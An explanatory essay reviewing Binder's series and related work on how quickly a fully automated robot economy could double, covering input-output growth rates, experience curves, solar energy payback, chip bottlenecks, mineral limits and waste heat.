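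Binder also lets the planner scrap existing buildings and equipment for parts, but this saves a few months at most. People are using most of that capital, and a house contains little that a factory needs.

The robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year after robots become able to do every task, assuming investors respond immediately. That is more than 300 times the number of humanoids that Smart Analytics Global expects manufacturers to ship in 2026, although Binder's robots need not all be humanoid. Binder acknowledges that a real economy would lose time at the start, but he thinks it would probably have built up its automation and machine-making before robots reached that point, which would shorten the transition.

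### Factories without people

In the first two parts, robots take over an economy that people designed for themselves. A mining company buys lunch for its workers, rents offices for its managers and pays for a payroll system, and the tables include all this in the cost of ore. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder removes from the tables the capital and services that exist only because the workers are human. Removing offices makes the biggest difference. He also cuts 10% from things that partly serve people, such as trucks with driver's cabs and industrial buildings with locker rooms and car parks.

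The maximum rate rises from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. Binder is more confident in this than in anything else in Part 3. Offices do seem an easy case, but he has to guess how much work from lawyers, accountants and management consultants an automated firm would still need, and he calls his estimate crude.

The other changes in Part 3 are less certain:

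- **Better management.** In a typical industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could remove about a third of the spread between plants.
- **Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.** If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years spends nearly all its life as a negligible part of the capital stock, so durability is hardly worth paying for. The limits on how far designers could take this are engineering estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with no measurements behind them.
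- **More labour and less machinery.** Machine labour would cost about 8% of today's wages in the model, so factories would use much more of it. Binder extrapolates here from studies of small wage changes.

Together with the removal of human facilities, these give a rate of 1.28 to 1.41.

Binder also looks at old production methods. The US tables go back to 1947, and the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised capital per unit of output. If labour became almost free, the old methods could be better. For 97 products that he can compare across time, Binder's model uses the cheapest method from five different years. The rate reaches 1.12 if he includes only products measured in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, and removes the human facilities. With all 97 products, better management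 and cheaper equipment, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

Binder's central estimate for Part 3 is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower rate looks much better supported than the higher one, for which he compares machinery by its inflation-adjusted price and adds several uncertain gains. Lags also cancel part of each improvement, as they do in the payback estimates.

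### Why the figures differ

Binder's three parts give many growth rates that look as if they should match. Most of the differences come from how many industries or which costs he includes.

| Rate per year | Source | Industries | Hours | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | Part 1 | 398 | Current | Free labour |
| 0.57 | Part 2 | 71 | Current | Free labour |
| 0.54 | Part 1, OECD data | 45 | Current | Free labour |
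| 0.79 | Part 1 | 398 | Emergency | Robots and computing |
| 0.71 | Part 2 | 71 | Emergency | Robots and computing |
| 0.68 | Part 3 | 398 | Emergency | Robots, computing, a separate lag for each industry |
| 0.59 | Part 1 | 398 | Emergency | Robots, computing, mining costs, two uniform lags |

Part 2 uses 71 industries because solving for the best path with 398 would take too long. Coarser tables give lower rates because in them a growing economy has to buy the average product of a broad group, including things it doesn't need. The 0.68 in Part 3 leaves out the higher mining costs, so it should be compared with 0.66 rather than 0.59.

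Binder also revised Part 1 on 9 May 2026 to make the robot and computing industries more realistic. This lowered the growth rates moderately, so figures quoted from the original version are somewhat higher. Part 3 gives Part 1's result with lags as 0.63, but Part 1's own table has 0.66 for the same lags. The revision doesn't obviously explain the difference, since it moved the rates down.

### Would chips hold everything up?

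A commenter on Part 1 thought fairly fast growth was likely but suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because doubling their production every year with current technology could be tricky. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an online essay, adds that only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and that they cost about $300 million each. It also argues that manufacturers have to run real wafers through the factory to find out why some chips fail, however good their analysis is.

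Binder replied that Part 1 is about an economy already arranged for fast growth, rather than one starting with today's equipment. In such an economy, chips are a small share of all capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If chips take a long time to make, the economy can start making more of them earlier.

The arithmetic supports him on this point. Suppose chips took three years to arrive. At a growth rate of 0.59, the economy would grow to 5.9 times its size during the wait (*e*^(0.59 × 3)), so it would have to commit 5.9 times as much to chip production as it would without a delay. Data centres make up about 0.5% of the fastest-growing economy's output. Even if the delay multiplied that entire share by 5.9, it would be only about 3%.

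The commenter wasn't persuaded, because it isn't clear that money can buy such a large expansion of a very complex industry. The shortage might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Another reader suggested that the problem might be limited to the most advanced chips, since older types are easier to make in quantity. Binder said he was sceptical of a chip bottleneck but hadn't investigated it in detail. He added that such a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

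That is a real possibility in Part 2. With only 71 industries, the model can't distinguish a shortage of advanced chips from a shortage of electronics in general, so its four-year doubling is little evidence either way. In Part 3, Binder gives chip factories a separate startup delay, plus 90 days to process a wafer, and the economy's overall growth rate hardly changes. But his main scenario assumes that AI cuts those times to about a third. He also leaves out order backlogs, arguing that they reflect a queue rather than the time needed to build something. This is reasonable for an economy in steady growth, where ASML would have expanded along with its customers, but in the first few years the queue could be what holds up production.

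American data are a poor guide to advanced chips because TSMC, which is based in Taiwan, made 90% of them in 2024, according to the Stanford review. Binder's reply is convincing for the long-run growth rate, but nobody has yet modelled whether chip production could keep up during the transition.

### Fixed technology and broad sectors

Holding technology fixed probably makes the estimates too low overall. Real factories get cheaper to build as people build more of them, and the model leaves out this learning. Official depreciation rates also include obsolescence, which wouldn't occur if technology stood still. But the capital tables cover only equipment and buildings, which raises the estimates by leaving out the cost of copying the know-how needed to run a new plant. That omission may be reasonable for software, but some of a chip factory's know-how has to be rediscovered on its own machines.

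The model also can't be used to predict whether full automation will happen, because it assumes that it will. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. Binder would probably accept much of this, since he writes in Part 1 that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a prediction that full automation won't happen, and that such a prediction "may be right".

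The full model measures everything in dollars, but prices don't affect its growth rate as long as each sector sells a single product at one price. If the price of power doubled in the two-sector example, each machine would use twice as many dollars' worth of power, but each dollar of power would need half as much equipment, so the growth rate would still be 0.55.

Real sectors combine different products. The 2017 tables put iron ore in the same industry as gold, for instance, so producing more iron appears to require some more gold mines as well. This kind of error makes growth look too slow. Sector averages can also make growth look too fast, when a specialised product with no substitute is harder to expand than the rest of its sector. Chip factories, for example, get the average capital intensity of all computer and electronics manufacturing, including plants that mainly assemble finished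 parts. The model also treats the economy as closed, so it assumes that American industry could make every imported component the same way it makes its own products.

The capital figures may also be too low, because Binder uses values after depreciation. A ten-year-old press might count at half its original cost, which is correct if it now makes half as many parts. But many machines work almost as well as new ones until they are retired. A rapidly growing economy would have to buy nearly all its equipment new, at full price, so if old machines still do most of their original work, a new factory costs more than the model assumes and growth is slower.

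## Could the doubling time fall to months or weeks?

Binder's estimate of four to eight months in Part 3 relies mostly on methods that industry uses now or has used before. There are two arguments that the doubling time could be shorter. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate from how costs fall as production rises, and think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks. Binder starts from physics and calculates how quickly a solar power system could produce the energy to build another one. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doublings on the Forethought podcast.

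### Experience curves

A robot that costs half as much to make pays for itself in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar therefore assume that the growth rate doubles whenever robots become twice as easy to make. They estimate how often that would happen using experience curves, which show how much unit cost has fallen each time cumulative production has doubled.

Wright first described the pattern in 1936, in aircraft manufacturing. Each doubling of the number of aeroplanes built cut their cost by about 20%, according to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021). The usual formula, which also appears in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), is

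*Y* = *aX*^*b*,

where *X* is the number of units produced so far, *Y* is the average cost of a unit, *a* is the cost of the first one and *b* is a negative number. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2^*b*, so the fall per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2^*b*. The cost halves after −1/*b* doublings. At Wright's 20%, *b* is about −0.32 and halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings.

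There is no trustworthy curve for robots, so Davidson and Hadshar collect figures for other sectors:

| Sector | Doublings of production that halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 |
| Energy | 2–10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |
| Robots | 1 |

They conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which corresponds to learning rates of 50% to 13%. The robot figure comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. The range also leaves out the slowest chemical, energy and farm products, although a robot economy would need at least chemicals and energy.

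The figures for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from Bloom and colleagues (2020), who counted cumulative spending on research rather than production. On that measure, 0.2 doublings means that chip costs halved whenever cumulative research spending rose by 15%. Davidson and Hadshar assume that robot research would double whenever the number of robots did, since more robots provide more data and more chances to experiment. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess about how a robot economy would spend its resources.

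Suppose output initially doubles in one year, as the payback method estimates, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of output. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Output therefore grows 512-fold in 5.25 years, instead of the nine years it would take at a constant growth rate. If the pattern continued, output would become infinite at six years, so the pattern has to break down before then.

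The result depends on more than the number of doublings. The fusion cost model in *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* applies learning only to the parts of a plant that are likely to benefit from repetition. In a robot economy, some costs might not fall either, and construction might still take time. The table shows what these changes do to the same calculation:

| Assumption | Time for nine doublings | Time for the tenth |
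|---|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 9 years | 12 months |
| Cost halves every five doublings | 7 years | 6 months |
| Cost halves every three doublings | 5.25 years | 6.5 weeks |
| The same, but a fifth of the cost never falls | 6 years | 3.6 months |
| The same, but new capital always takes three months to start working | 5.8 years | 2.7 months |
| Cost halves every doubling | 2 years | 17 hours |

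The stubborn fifth and the three-month lag hardly change how long the first nine doublings take, but both make the tenth much slower. So an economy could grow hundreds of times larger within six years without its doubling time ever falling to weeks.

### Do the curves hold at high speed?

Nobody has observed an experience curve in an economy that doubles every few months. Curves from slower industries may be misleading because other things also improve while production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) credits Sahal with showing in 1979 that if costs fall exponentially over time and production rises exponentially, plotting cost against production gives exactly Wright's curve. Production has grown fairly smoothly in most of the industries studied, so it is hard to tell from the data how much of the fall in costs came from learning and how much would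 have happened over time anyway.

For example, suppose output of a product doubles every three years and its cost falls by 20% per doubling. The cost halves in a little over nine years. If production experience caused the whole decline, doubling output every year would halve the cost in about three years. If the cause was progress elsewhere, such as better computers and materials, the cost would still take about nine years to halve, however quickly the factories multiplied. Both probably contribute. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports the economist William Nordhaus's claim that estimates of learning are generally too high because they ignore innovation from outside the industry.

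This outside innovation could also speed up, since AI would do much of the research. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and thinks their inventions would soon make his fixed-technology estimates obsolete. A model should treat research and production separately if they grow at different rates, as *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* points out, but forecasters rarely have the data to do this.

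Adding researchers may not speed up progress proportionally. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* imagines a firm sending more and more engineers to speed up an assembly line. They make faster progress at first, but there is a limit to what any number of them can achieve in five minutes. Artificial engineers would also face a limit, even though they think faster, because they would still have to build the new machine and test it.

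New methods also take time to spread. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* attributes the diminishing returns of learning partly to the difficulty of renewing infrastructure and training workers quickly. Neither seems a serious obstacle here, because robots could copy a skill as software, and after three doublings seven-eighths of all equipment would be new anyway.

A bigger problem is that falling costs don't necessarily help an economy copy itself faster. The maximum growth rate that Binder calculates for US industry has fallen since 1947, even though manufacturers cut costs over that period, largely by saving labour. In a robot economy, engineers would try to save capital and energy instead. This might be easy, because firms have had less reason to try it, but we can't tell from past cost curves.

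Learning from production also stops when production can't grow any further, but Davidson and Hadshar argue that doubling times could become very short before then. When they wrote, people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies, which allows a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. Starting from one year, the doubling time would fall to a few days if it halved every five doublings, to a few hours if it halved every three, and to less than a second if it halved every one, though they don't expect sub-second doublings.

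They caution that the calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure. This matters for energy, for example, because the world already uses about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts). Capturing 5% of sunlight would provide about 10,000 terawatts, which leaves room for only nine doublings. If the doubling time halves every three doublings, it would fall from a year to six or seven weeks for energy. Reaching two weeks would take about 14 doublings. Solar panels have room for more doublings because they supply only a small part of today's energy, but the steel and copper industries are in much the same position as energy.

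A fall in the doubling time from a year to a few months seems plausible. It requires the growth rate to double only once or twice, and the gains could come from better management or cheaper equipment as well as experience. Weekly doublings would require the curves to hold far beyond the range of the data, and for every important kind of capital.

### Energy payback time

In the fourth part of his series, Binder asks how fast growth could be if engineers had decades to improve the technology but had to respect known physical limits. He starts with energy because every industrial process uses it.

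The energy payback time, which Shulman used to estimate a one-month doubling time, limits how fast solar panels can multiply. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. If all this energy went into making new panels, their number could grow at a rate of at most 1/10 per day and would take at least 0.693 × 10 ≈ 7 days to double, even if labour, land and factories cost nothing.

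Present-day solar power is much slower. A utility-scale silicon panel takes about a year to repay the energy used to make it. Binder calculates that if the fully automated US economy replaced fossil fuels with electricity from today's solar plants, the power industry's payback time would be nearly 1.6 years. The whole economy could then grow at no more than 0.48 a year, doubling every 1.4 years at best. If it kept using fossil fuels, it could double in about seven months, not counting construction lags. In his essay for general readers, Binder says electrification would bring doubling times closer to two years than one, perhaps because he includes lags there.

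Using less energy per kilogram of material, or fewer kilograms, would shorten the payback time. The first option offers little, because thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. These plants have barely improved in decades. Large savings must therefore come from lighter equipment.

### A solar grid that lasts one year

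Today's solar panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs every part of his system to last one year, since durability is hardly worth paying for in a fast-growing economy.

The panel is a thin plastic sheet, like those farmers lay over soil, that a machine unrolls and staples to the ground. Between its plastic layers are two films of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well, each half a micrometre thick. A square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams, including staples, and delivers about 40 watts averaged over day and night at a sunny site.

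Cables take the power to converters, which raise the voltage, and aluminium lines on steel towers carry it 1,000 km. For the night, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron ore into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust. They waste almost half the electricity, but the ore is nearly free. For each part of the system, the time needed to repay its energy is:

| Part | Days of the system's output |
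|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 2.0 |
| Total | 10.4 |

The cables, converters and lines take more energy to make than the panels and batteries combined. The payback time would be 4.3 days if factories stood next to the panels and 28 days if the power had to travel 3,000 km. If every material were made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time of the 1,000 km system would be 3.4 days.

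Because of the short lifetime, the whole system would have to be replaced every year, but even if the economy stopped growing, this would take only 10.4/365, or about 3%, of its output, plus some energy for the factories.

Some of the technology doesn't exist at the necessary scale. The best perovskite cells of this type convert 28% of sunlight in the laboratory. Binder expects 22–25% from a complete panel but uses the top of that range in his calculation. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only hundreds of hours, and a year has 8,760. If it fails, using simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from 55% to 50%.

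Binder developed the design with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, and nobody has built or tested the complete system. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously but thinks a payback of about ten days is fairly robust, because the energy needed to build the system is spread over many components. This limits the effect of errors in individual parts. If the panels took twice as much energy as he thinks, the payback time would rise by less than two days. It wouldn't help if one-year designs generally turned out too flimsy or needed much more maintenance. The supply of some minerals could also limit how many of these systems people build.

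### Adding factories and delays

The ten-day figure doesn't include the energy needed to build the factories. Fast growth leaves little time to spread this energy over the factories' output, as with the cost of robot factories in the payback estimates.

Binder estimates that it would take 2.6 terajoules to build a lightweight version of the steel cell in which a smelter makes aluminium. The aluminium it makes in a year would take about 62 terajoules, so after 16 days, as much energy has gone into the metal as into the cell. He estimates this break-even time for each of the 36 processes that the grid requires. The longer times, such as the 151 days for a plant making silicon power devices, matter a great deal at high growth rates.

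If *g* is the growth rate per day, the factories add an amount to the payback time that is itself proportional to *g*. For the 1,000 km system, this gives

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1.

The first term is the energy for the grid, and the second is the energy for the factories. The solution is *g* = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Without the second term, the doubling time would be seven days.

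Binder then adds production lags. Many steps take only hours, but a solar field that robots finish at sunset can't generate power until morning, and a new aluminium cell must warm up slowly or its lining cracks. He allows two to three weeks for building most factories and up to five weeks for those that run hottest.

| What the calculation includes, for the 1,000 km system | Shortest doubling time |
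|---|---|
| Grid | 7 days |
| Grid, with lags | 9 days |
| Grid and factories | 13 days |
| Grid and factories, with lags | 16 days |
| Grid and factories as capital-intensive as today's, no lags | 32 days |

Claude also estimated the weight of each factory and how long it would take to build, so the 16-day figure depends on many engineering guesses. The last row is a useful check because it replaces the imagined factories with data from the US input-output tables. With those data, the energy system could still double in about a month, or somewhat longer once lags are included.

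Binder repeats the full calculation with and without batteries, and with and without long transmission lines. He also adds transport or waiting times of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain. The shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

### Why the whole economy would be slower

These results are an upper limit on growth only for economies that run on this kind of energy system. They show that energy need not prevent an economy from doubling in weeks, but the economy might still double more slowly, because the calculation includes only what the grid and its factories need.

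A growth ceiling based on one industry can be far too high. In the earlier example with two industries, adding one unit of yearly power output takes three machines, and producing those machines takes 0.68 units of power. The power industry's payback time alone would therefore allow growth of 1/0.68 = 1.47 a year. The same calculation for the machine industry gives 0.88. But the economy can grow at only 0.55 a year, because it has to expand both industries at once.

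Binder's figures for the US economy show a much larger gap. With today's fossil fuels, oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any industry and could double on its own in four weeks, but the whole economy needs seven months. When he assumes energy is free, the economy still takes five and a half months to double, because it needs so many machine tools, buildings and other equipment. Better solar panels alone therefore can't bring the doubling time down to weeks.

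Binder doesn't expect mining or smelting to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from physical principles.

Chips look like the most difficult case. If the economy doubles every year, starting more chips early makes up for long production delays, but this doesn't work if it doubles much faster. Binder allows 90 days for processing a wafer. In that time, the economy would grow eightfold if it doubled every month, and about 86-fold if it doubled every two weeks. If the delay multiplied the whole 0.5% of output that goes to data centres, their share would rise to about 4% with monthly doubling and 30% with two-week doubling.

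The machines that make chips take even longer. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* says that ASML can make about 65 of its most advanced lithography machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. The essay assumes that there are no humanoid robots, and full automation would presumably shorten these times. But an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so lead times would have to fall to weeks, or the economy would have to use chips that are easier to make. Binder makes a similar substitution in his solar design, replacing silicon carbide, whose crystals grow too slowly, with ordinary silicon and accepting a heavier converter.

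### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast replication could become by looking at animals with brains, because bacteria, some of which double in hours, may be too simple to build complex machines. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days at 29°C, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 in eight days, a doubling time of just over a day. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double in about six weeks in good conditions, according to a school biology textbook.

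The fly calculation assumes that every egg survives and food is unlimited, but it still shows that physics allows a complicated object with sensors, muscles and a brain to copy itself within days. Davidson and Hadshar treat doubling times of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. The fly is better evidence that such speeds are possible than that nothing could be faster, because evolution doesn't select only for fast reproduction and need not have produced the fastest possible design.

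But a fly's food contains energy that plants captured and molecules that they assembled, whereas an industrial economy must also double its equivalent of the plants. Binder's comparison with algae avoids this problem. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria live on sunlight and simple chemicals, and double every couple of hours in good conditions. He notes, however, that they can't generate electricity, hold a large stable structure or carry energy over long distances.

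Animals also reproduce without making anything like steel or computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar say that, to be useful, self-replicating machines would have to be able to build the machines that make everything else in a modern economy. Self-replicating machines might have an instinct to stop multiplying under certain conditions and start building, or they might take instructions from an AI. Flies have no such instinct, and there is no code for programming them. We can therefore infer little from how fast animals breed about how long it would take to build a steelworks.

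The fastest estimates therefore depend on nanotechnology that works as fast as living cells but can also build industrial products. Binder's energy limits would still apply. If the machines stored power overnight and sent it across a country, he expects doubling would still take weeks. If they did all their work where the sunlight fell, only the panel's thickness would limit them, and he can't rule out doublings in several days. With current processes, the bare panel takes 1.2 days to generate the energy used to make it, so it could not double in less than about 20 hours. If making the same film took only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the limit would be about six hours.

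## How large could industry grow on Earth before it ran into limits?

Industry could double its energy use about eight times before solar panels covered all the land on Earth, though fuel, metals or waste heat could limit growth sooner. At one doubling a year, this roughly 256-fold growth would take only about eight years.

The count of doublings comes from Binder, who calculates the materials needed for his lightweight solar grid at several sizes, starting with the 18 terawatts (TW) that the world uses now. His largest grid supplies 6 petawatts (PW, or 6,000 TW), roughly what his panels would deliver if they covered all the land on Earth at 40 watts per square metre. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which energy use grows, so reaching 1 PW takes log₂(1,000/18) = 5.8 doublings.

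| Solar power | Share of land | Doublings from 18 TW | Doubling every two years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 2% | 2.5 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 months |
| 1 PW | 17% | 5.8 | 12 years | 5.8 years | 5.8 months |
| 6 PW | 100% | 8.4 | 17 years | 8.4 years | 8.4 months |

These times apply once the economy is growing at the stated rate. The first doubling of energy output would probably take longer, about four years in Binder's model of the transition.

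The 6 PW figure assumes that every place is as sunny as a good solar site, and it leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. If solar panels covered only a tenth of the land, industry would stop growing at 600 TW, after 5.1 doublings. Covering the oceans as well as all the land would add at most 1.8 doublings to the 6 PW case. Binder assumes that one unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel, which could add another 1.6. Large errors in the estimate of available energy therefore change the date when growth stops by only a few doubling times.

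### Oil would run short first

Binder estimates that people have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover another 1,500 billion. Roughly a third of the oil used so far, 500 billion barrels, went into making today's buildings and equipment. Making three more sets in the same way would take 1,500 billion barrels, so quadrupling the economy, which is only two doublings, would use up the remaining oil even if nobody burned any for transport or heating.

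Gas would last longer, because people have used only 16% of it. An economy ten times larger would raise that to 88%. Coal could support an economy many times larger than today's, but Binder thinks burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. Factories can make liquid fuel from coal or gas, as a commenter on Part 1 pointed out, so an oil shortage alone wouldn't necessarily stop growth.

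Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth more than mining poorer ores would. In Binder's model, solar power with batteries and nuclear power both give slower growth than fossil fuels, even after he includes the rising cost of extraction.

This casts doubt on one of Binder's main results. His growth rate of 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years, is supposed to allow for the switch to renewable energy. But it is higher than the 0.48 he gets for an economy that runs on today's solar plants, even though only the 0.59 includes construction lags, which slow growth. An economy using today's methods could probably keep doubling every 1.2 years only while it burned fossil fuels. After that, it would need cheaper solar power, such as Binder's one-year panels.

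### Poorer ores and substitutes

Halving an ore's metal content doubles the rock miners must process for each tonne of metal, so Binder assumes that mining costs rise in inverse proportion to the grade. Copper worries him most. Miners worked ores of about 2% copper in 1900 and work ores of about 0.5% now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy would require mining about that much again. With an economy five times today's size, miners would be working 0.25% ores and would need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do now. At ten times today's size, the grade would be about 0.15% and they would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne.

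Copper could become far more expensive to extract once its concentration falls below about 0.1%. At that point, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. There may not be enough ore for the economy to grow tenfold. An economy that size, using copper as today's does, would contain about 8 billion tonnes, but geologists think 5–6 billion remain, including undiscovered deposits.

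Engineers would have to replace copper after about three doublings. The obvious choice is aluminium, which makes up 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large. Iron, the main material in a fast-growing economy, is also plentiful, and mining it would take at most 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne if the economy grew tenfold.

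Some minor metals have no equally good substitute. Dysprosium, for example, helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, and magnets made without rare earths are about a tenth as strong by the usual measure. Dysprosium occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners might have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium.

All this hardly affects growth in the model, because mining is a small part of the economy. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings. That lowers the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, which lengthens a doubling time of ten and a half months by about eight days. But the calculation assumes that the metal is available at some price, so it can't represent an outright shortage.

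Davidson and Hadshar don't expect such a shortage. They argue that better efficiency, substitutes and improved mining have always kept resource limits from capping economic growth. Shulman makes a similar argument about poorer ores in the 80,000 Hours interview. This record is encouraging, but it comes from economies that took decades to double. Copper grades took more than a century to fall by three quarters, which gave users time to adjust. Binder's figures imply that grades would halve in a little over two years if the economy doubled every year.

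### Materials for the solar grid

Binder's solar grid needs some rarer elements. He compares the amounts with reserves, which are the known deposits that miners can work profitably today. The table shows how large the grid could become before it used up the reserves of each element, assuming that nothing else used any:

| Element | Grid size that uses up reserves | Doublings from 18 TW |
|---|---|---|
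| Caesium | 60 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper | 1.1 PW | 5.9 |
| Lead | 1.6 PW | 6.4 |
| Iron | 3.2 PW | 7.5 |

Binder rounds the limits for caesium and iodine to 100 TW and the limit for tin to 1 PW. Neither caesium nor iodine looks like a serious obstacle, because factories could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and he thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. He doesn't discuss a replacement for tin. Nodules on the seafloor in one part of the Pacific contain about twice as much nickel as today's reserves, but as of 2025 nobody had mined them commercially.

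The grid would use up copper reserves before panels covered a fifth of the land. He also says that copper would become a constraint only after panels covered most of the land, which is correct only if miners could find and extract most of the 5–6 billion tonnes that geologists think exist.

The table counts only the material in the grid at any one time, and every part of the grid lasts one year. While the grid is growing fast, the scrap is small compared with new construction. But once the grid stops growing, recyclers would have to recover almost all of the material each year. If they recovered 90% of the tin from a 1 PW grid, they would still lose 1.2 million tonnes a year, a fifth of today's reserves. A large, stable grid would probably need more durable panels.

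### Waste heat

The Earth's surface is about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so 1 PW of industrial heat would add about 2 watts per square metre. This is close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the atmosphere.

A warmer planet radiates more heat into space, about 3.8 watts per square metre for each extra degree. At that rate, an extra 2 watts per square metre of heat would warm the planet by about half a degree. The actual warming would probably be two or three times as large, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

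| Added heat | Doublings from 18 TW | Watts per square metre | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.05°C |
| 1 PW | 5.8 | 2 | 0.5°C |
| 6 PW | 8.4 | 12 | 3°C |
| 121 PW (all the sunlight Earth absorbs) | 12.7 | 238 | 48°C |

If Earth produced a twentieth as much energy as it receives from the Sun, the planet would warm by about 3°C before feedbacks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore set the limit much too high when they write that Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced significantly more energy than it receives from the Sun.

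The table applies to fossil fuels, fission and fusion, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Nuclear plants typically turn a third of their heat into electricity, so supplying about 330 TW of electricity would add 1 PW of heat. Burning fossil fuels also adds carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

Solar panels mainly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The electricity they produce becomes heat where it is used, so panels add heat overall only if they are darker than what they cover. Suppose desert sand reflects 35% of the sunlight and a panel reflects 10%. With sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand did and delivers 40 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant would release about 120 watts of heat to supply the same power. Over a dark forest or the sea, the panel would add almost no heat.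 Solar power therefore allows much more growth than nuclear power, but covering the world's deserts with panels would still warm the planet.

Shulman says in the interview that if people built too many nuclear plants, "eventually the oceans would boil". He concludes that energy-hungry industries that produce information should move off the planet, since computers don't have to be near their users. One of his reasons is to protect nature, since a rich society might prefer its oceans without floating solar panels. The 80,000 Hours introduction calls waste heat the hardest limit to engineer around, while Shulman lists it alongside metals and room for solar panels.

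His argument works best for computing. Steel could be smelted elsewhere, but steel for a house on Earth would still have to be brought down. The argument also requires moving the machines, not just the power stations, because satellites that beamed down power from sunlight that would have missed the Earth would heat the planet just as nuclear power does.

### The "Kelvin limit"

In July 2026, a blog post called *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) drew attention to an estimate that waste heat could bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. The estimate comes from an April paper by a researcher at MIT's business school and another at the rocket company Blue Origin. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use could grow at a constant rate *r* before it reached various limits. The answer always has the form

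*t* = *k*/*r*,

where *k* is the natural logarithm of how many times larger energy use could become. For boiling, *k* is about 10, which gives 67 years at 15% a year and 1,000 years at 1%. Dividing 10 by 0.693 turns it into 14.4 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would get there in about 14 years.

The calculation applies a 15% growth rate to all the world's energy use, but that is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use alone. AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Even if it had used 1.5% of all energy, it would take 28 years at 15% growth to reach the world's current energy use. Including this delay puts the date at least 95 years away. The blog post also mistakenly treats the starting figure as the energy used by data centres alone.

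Boiling is also far too generous a limit. It would take about 440 PW of added heat, 2.5 times all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and *The Kelvin Limit* points out that Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before then. Industry would reach a limit of 1 PW of added heat almost nine doublings earlier. A *k* of 10 also implies a starting temperature of about 255 K, which is Earth's apparent temperature from space. Starting from the surface temperature of about 288 K removes roughly one more doubling.

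Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could burn, to sustain 15% growth for nearly 150 years. Heat would therefore stop fusion long before the fuel ran out. Their simulation leaves out the heat limit and has fusion expanding until 2200.

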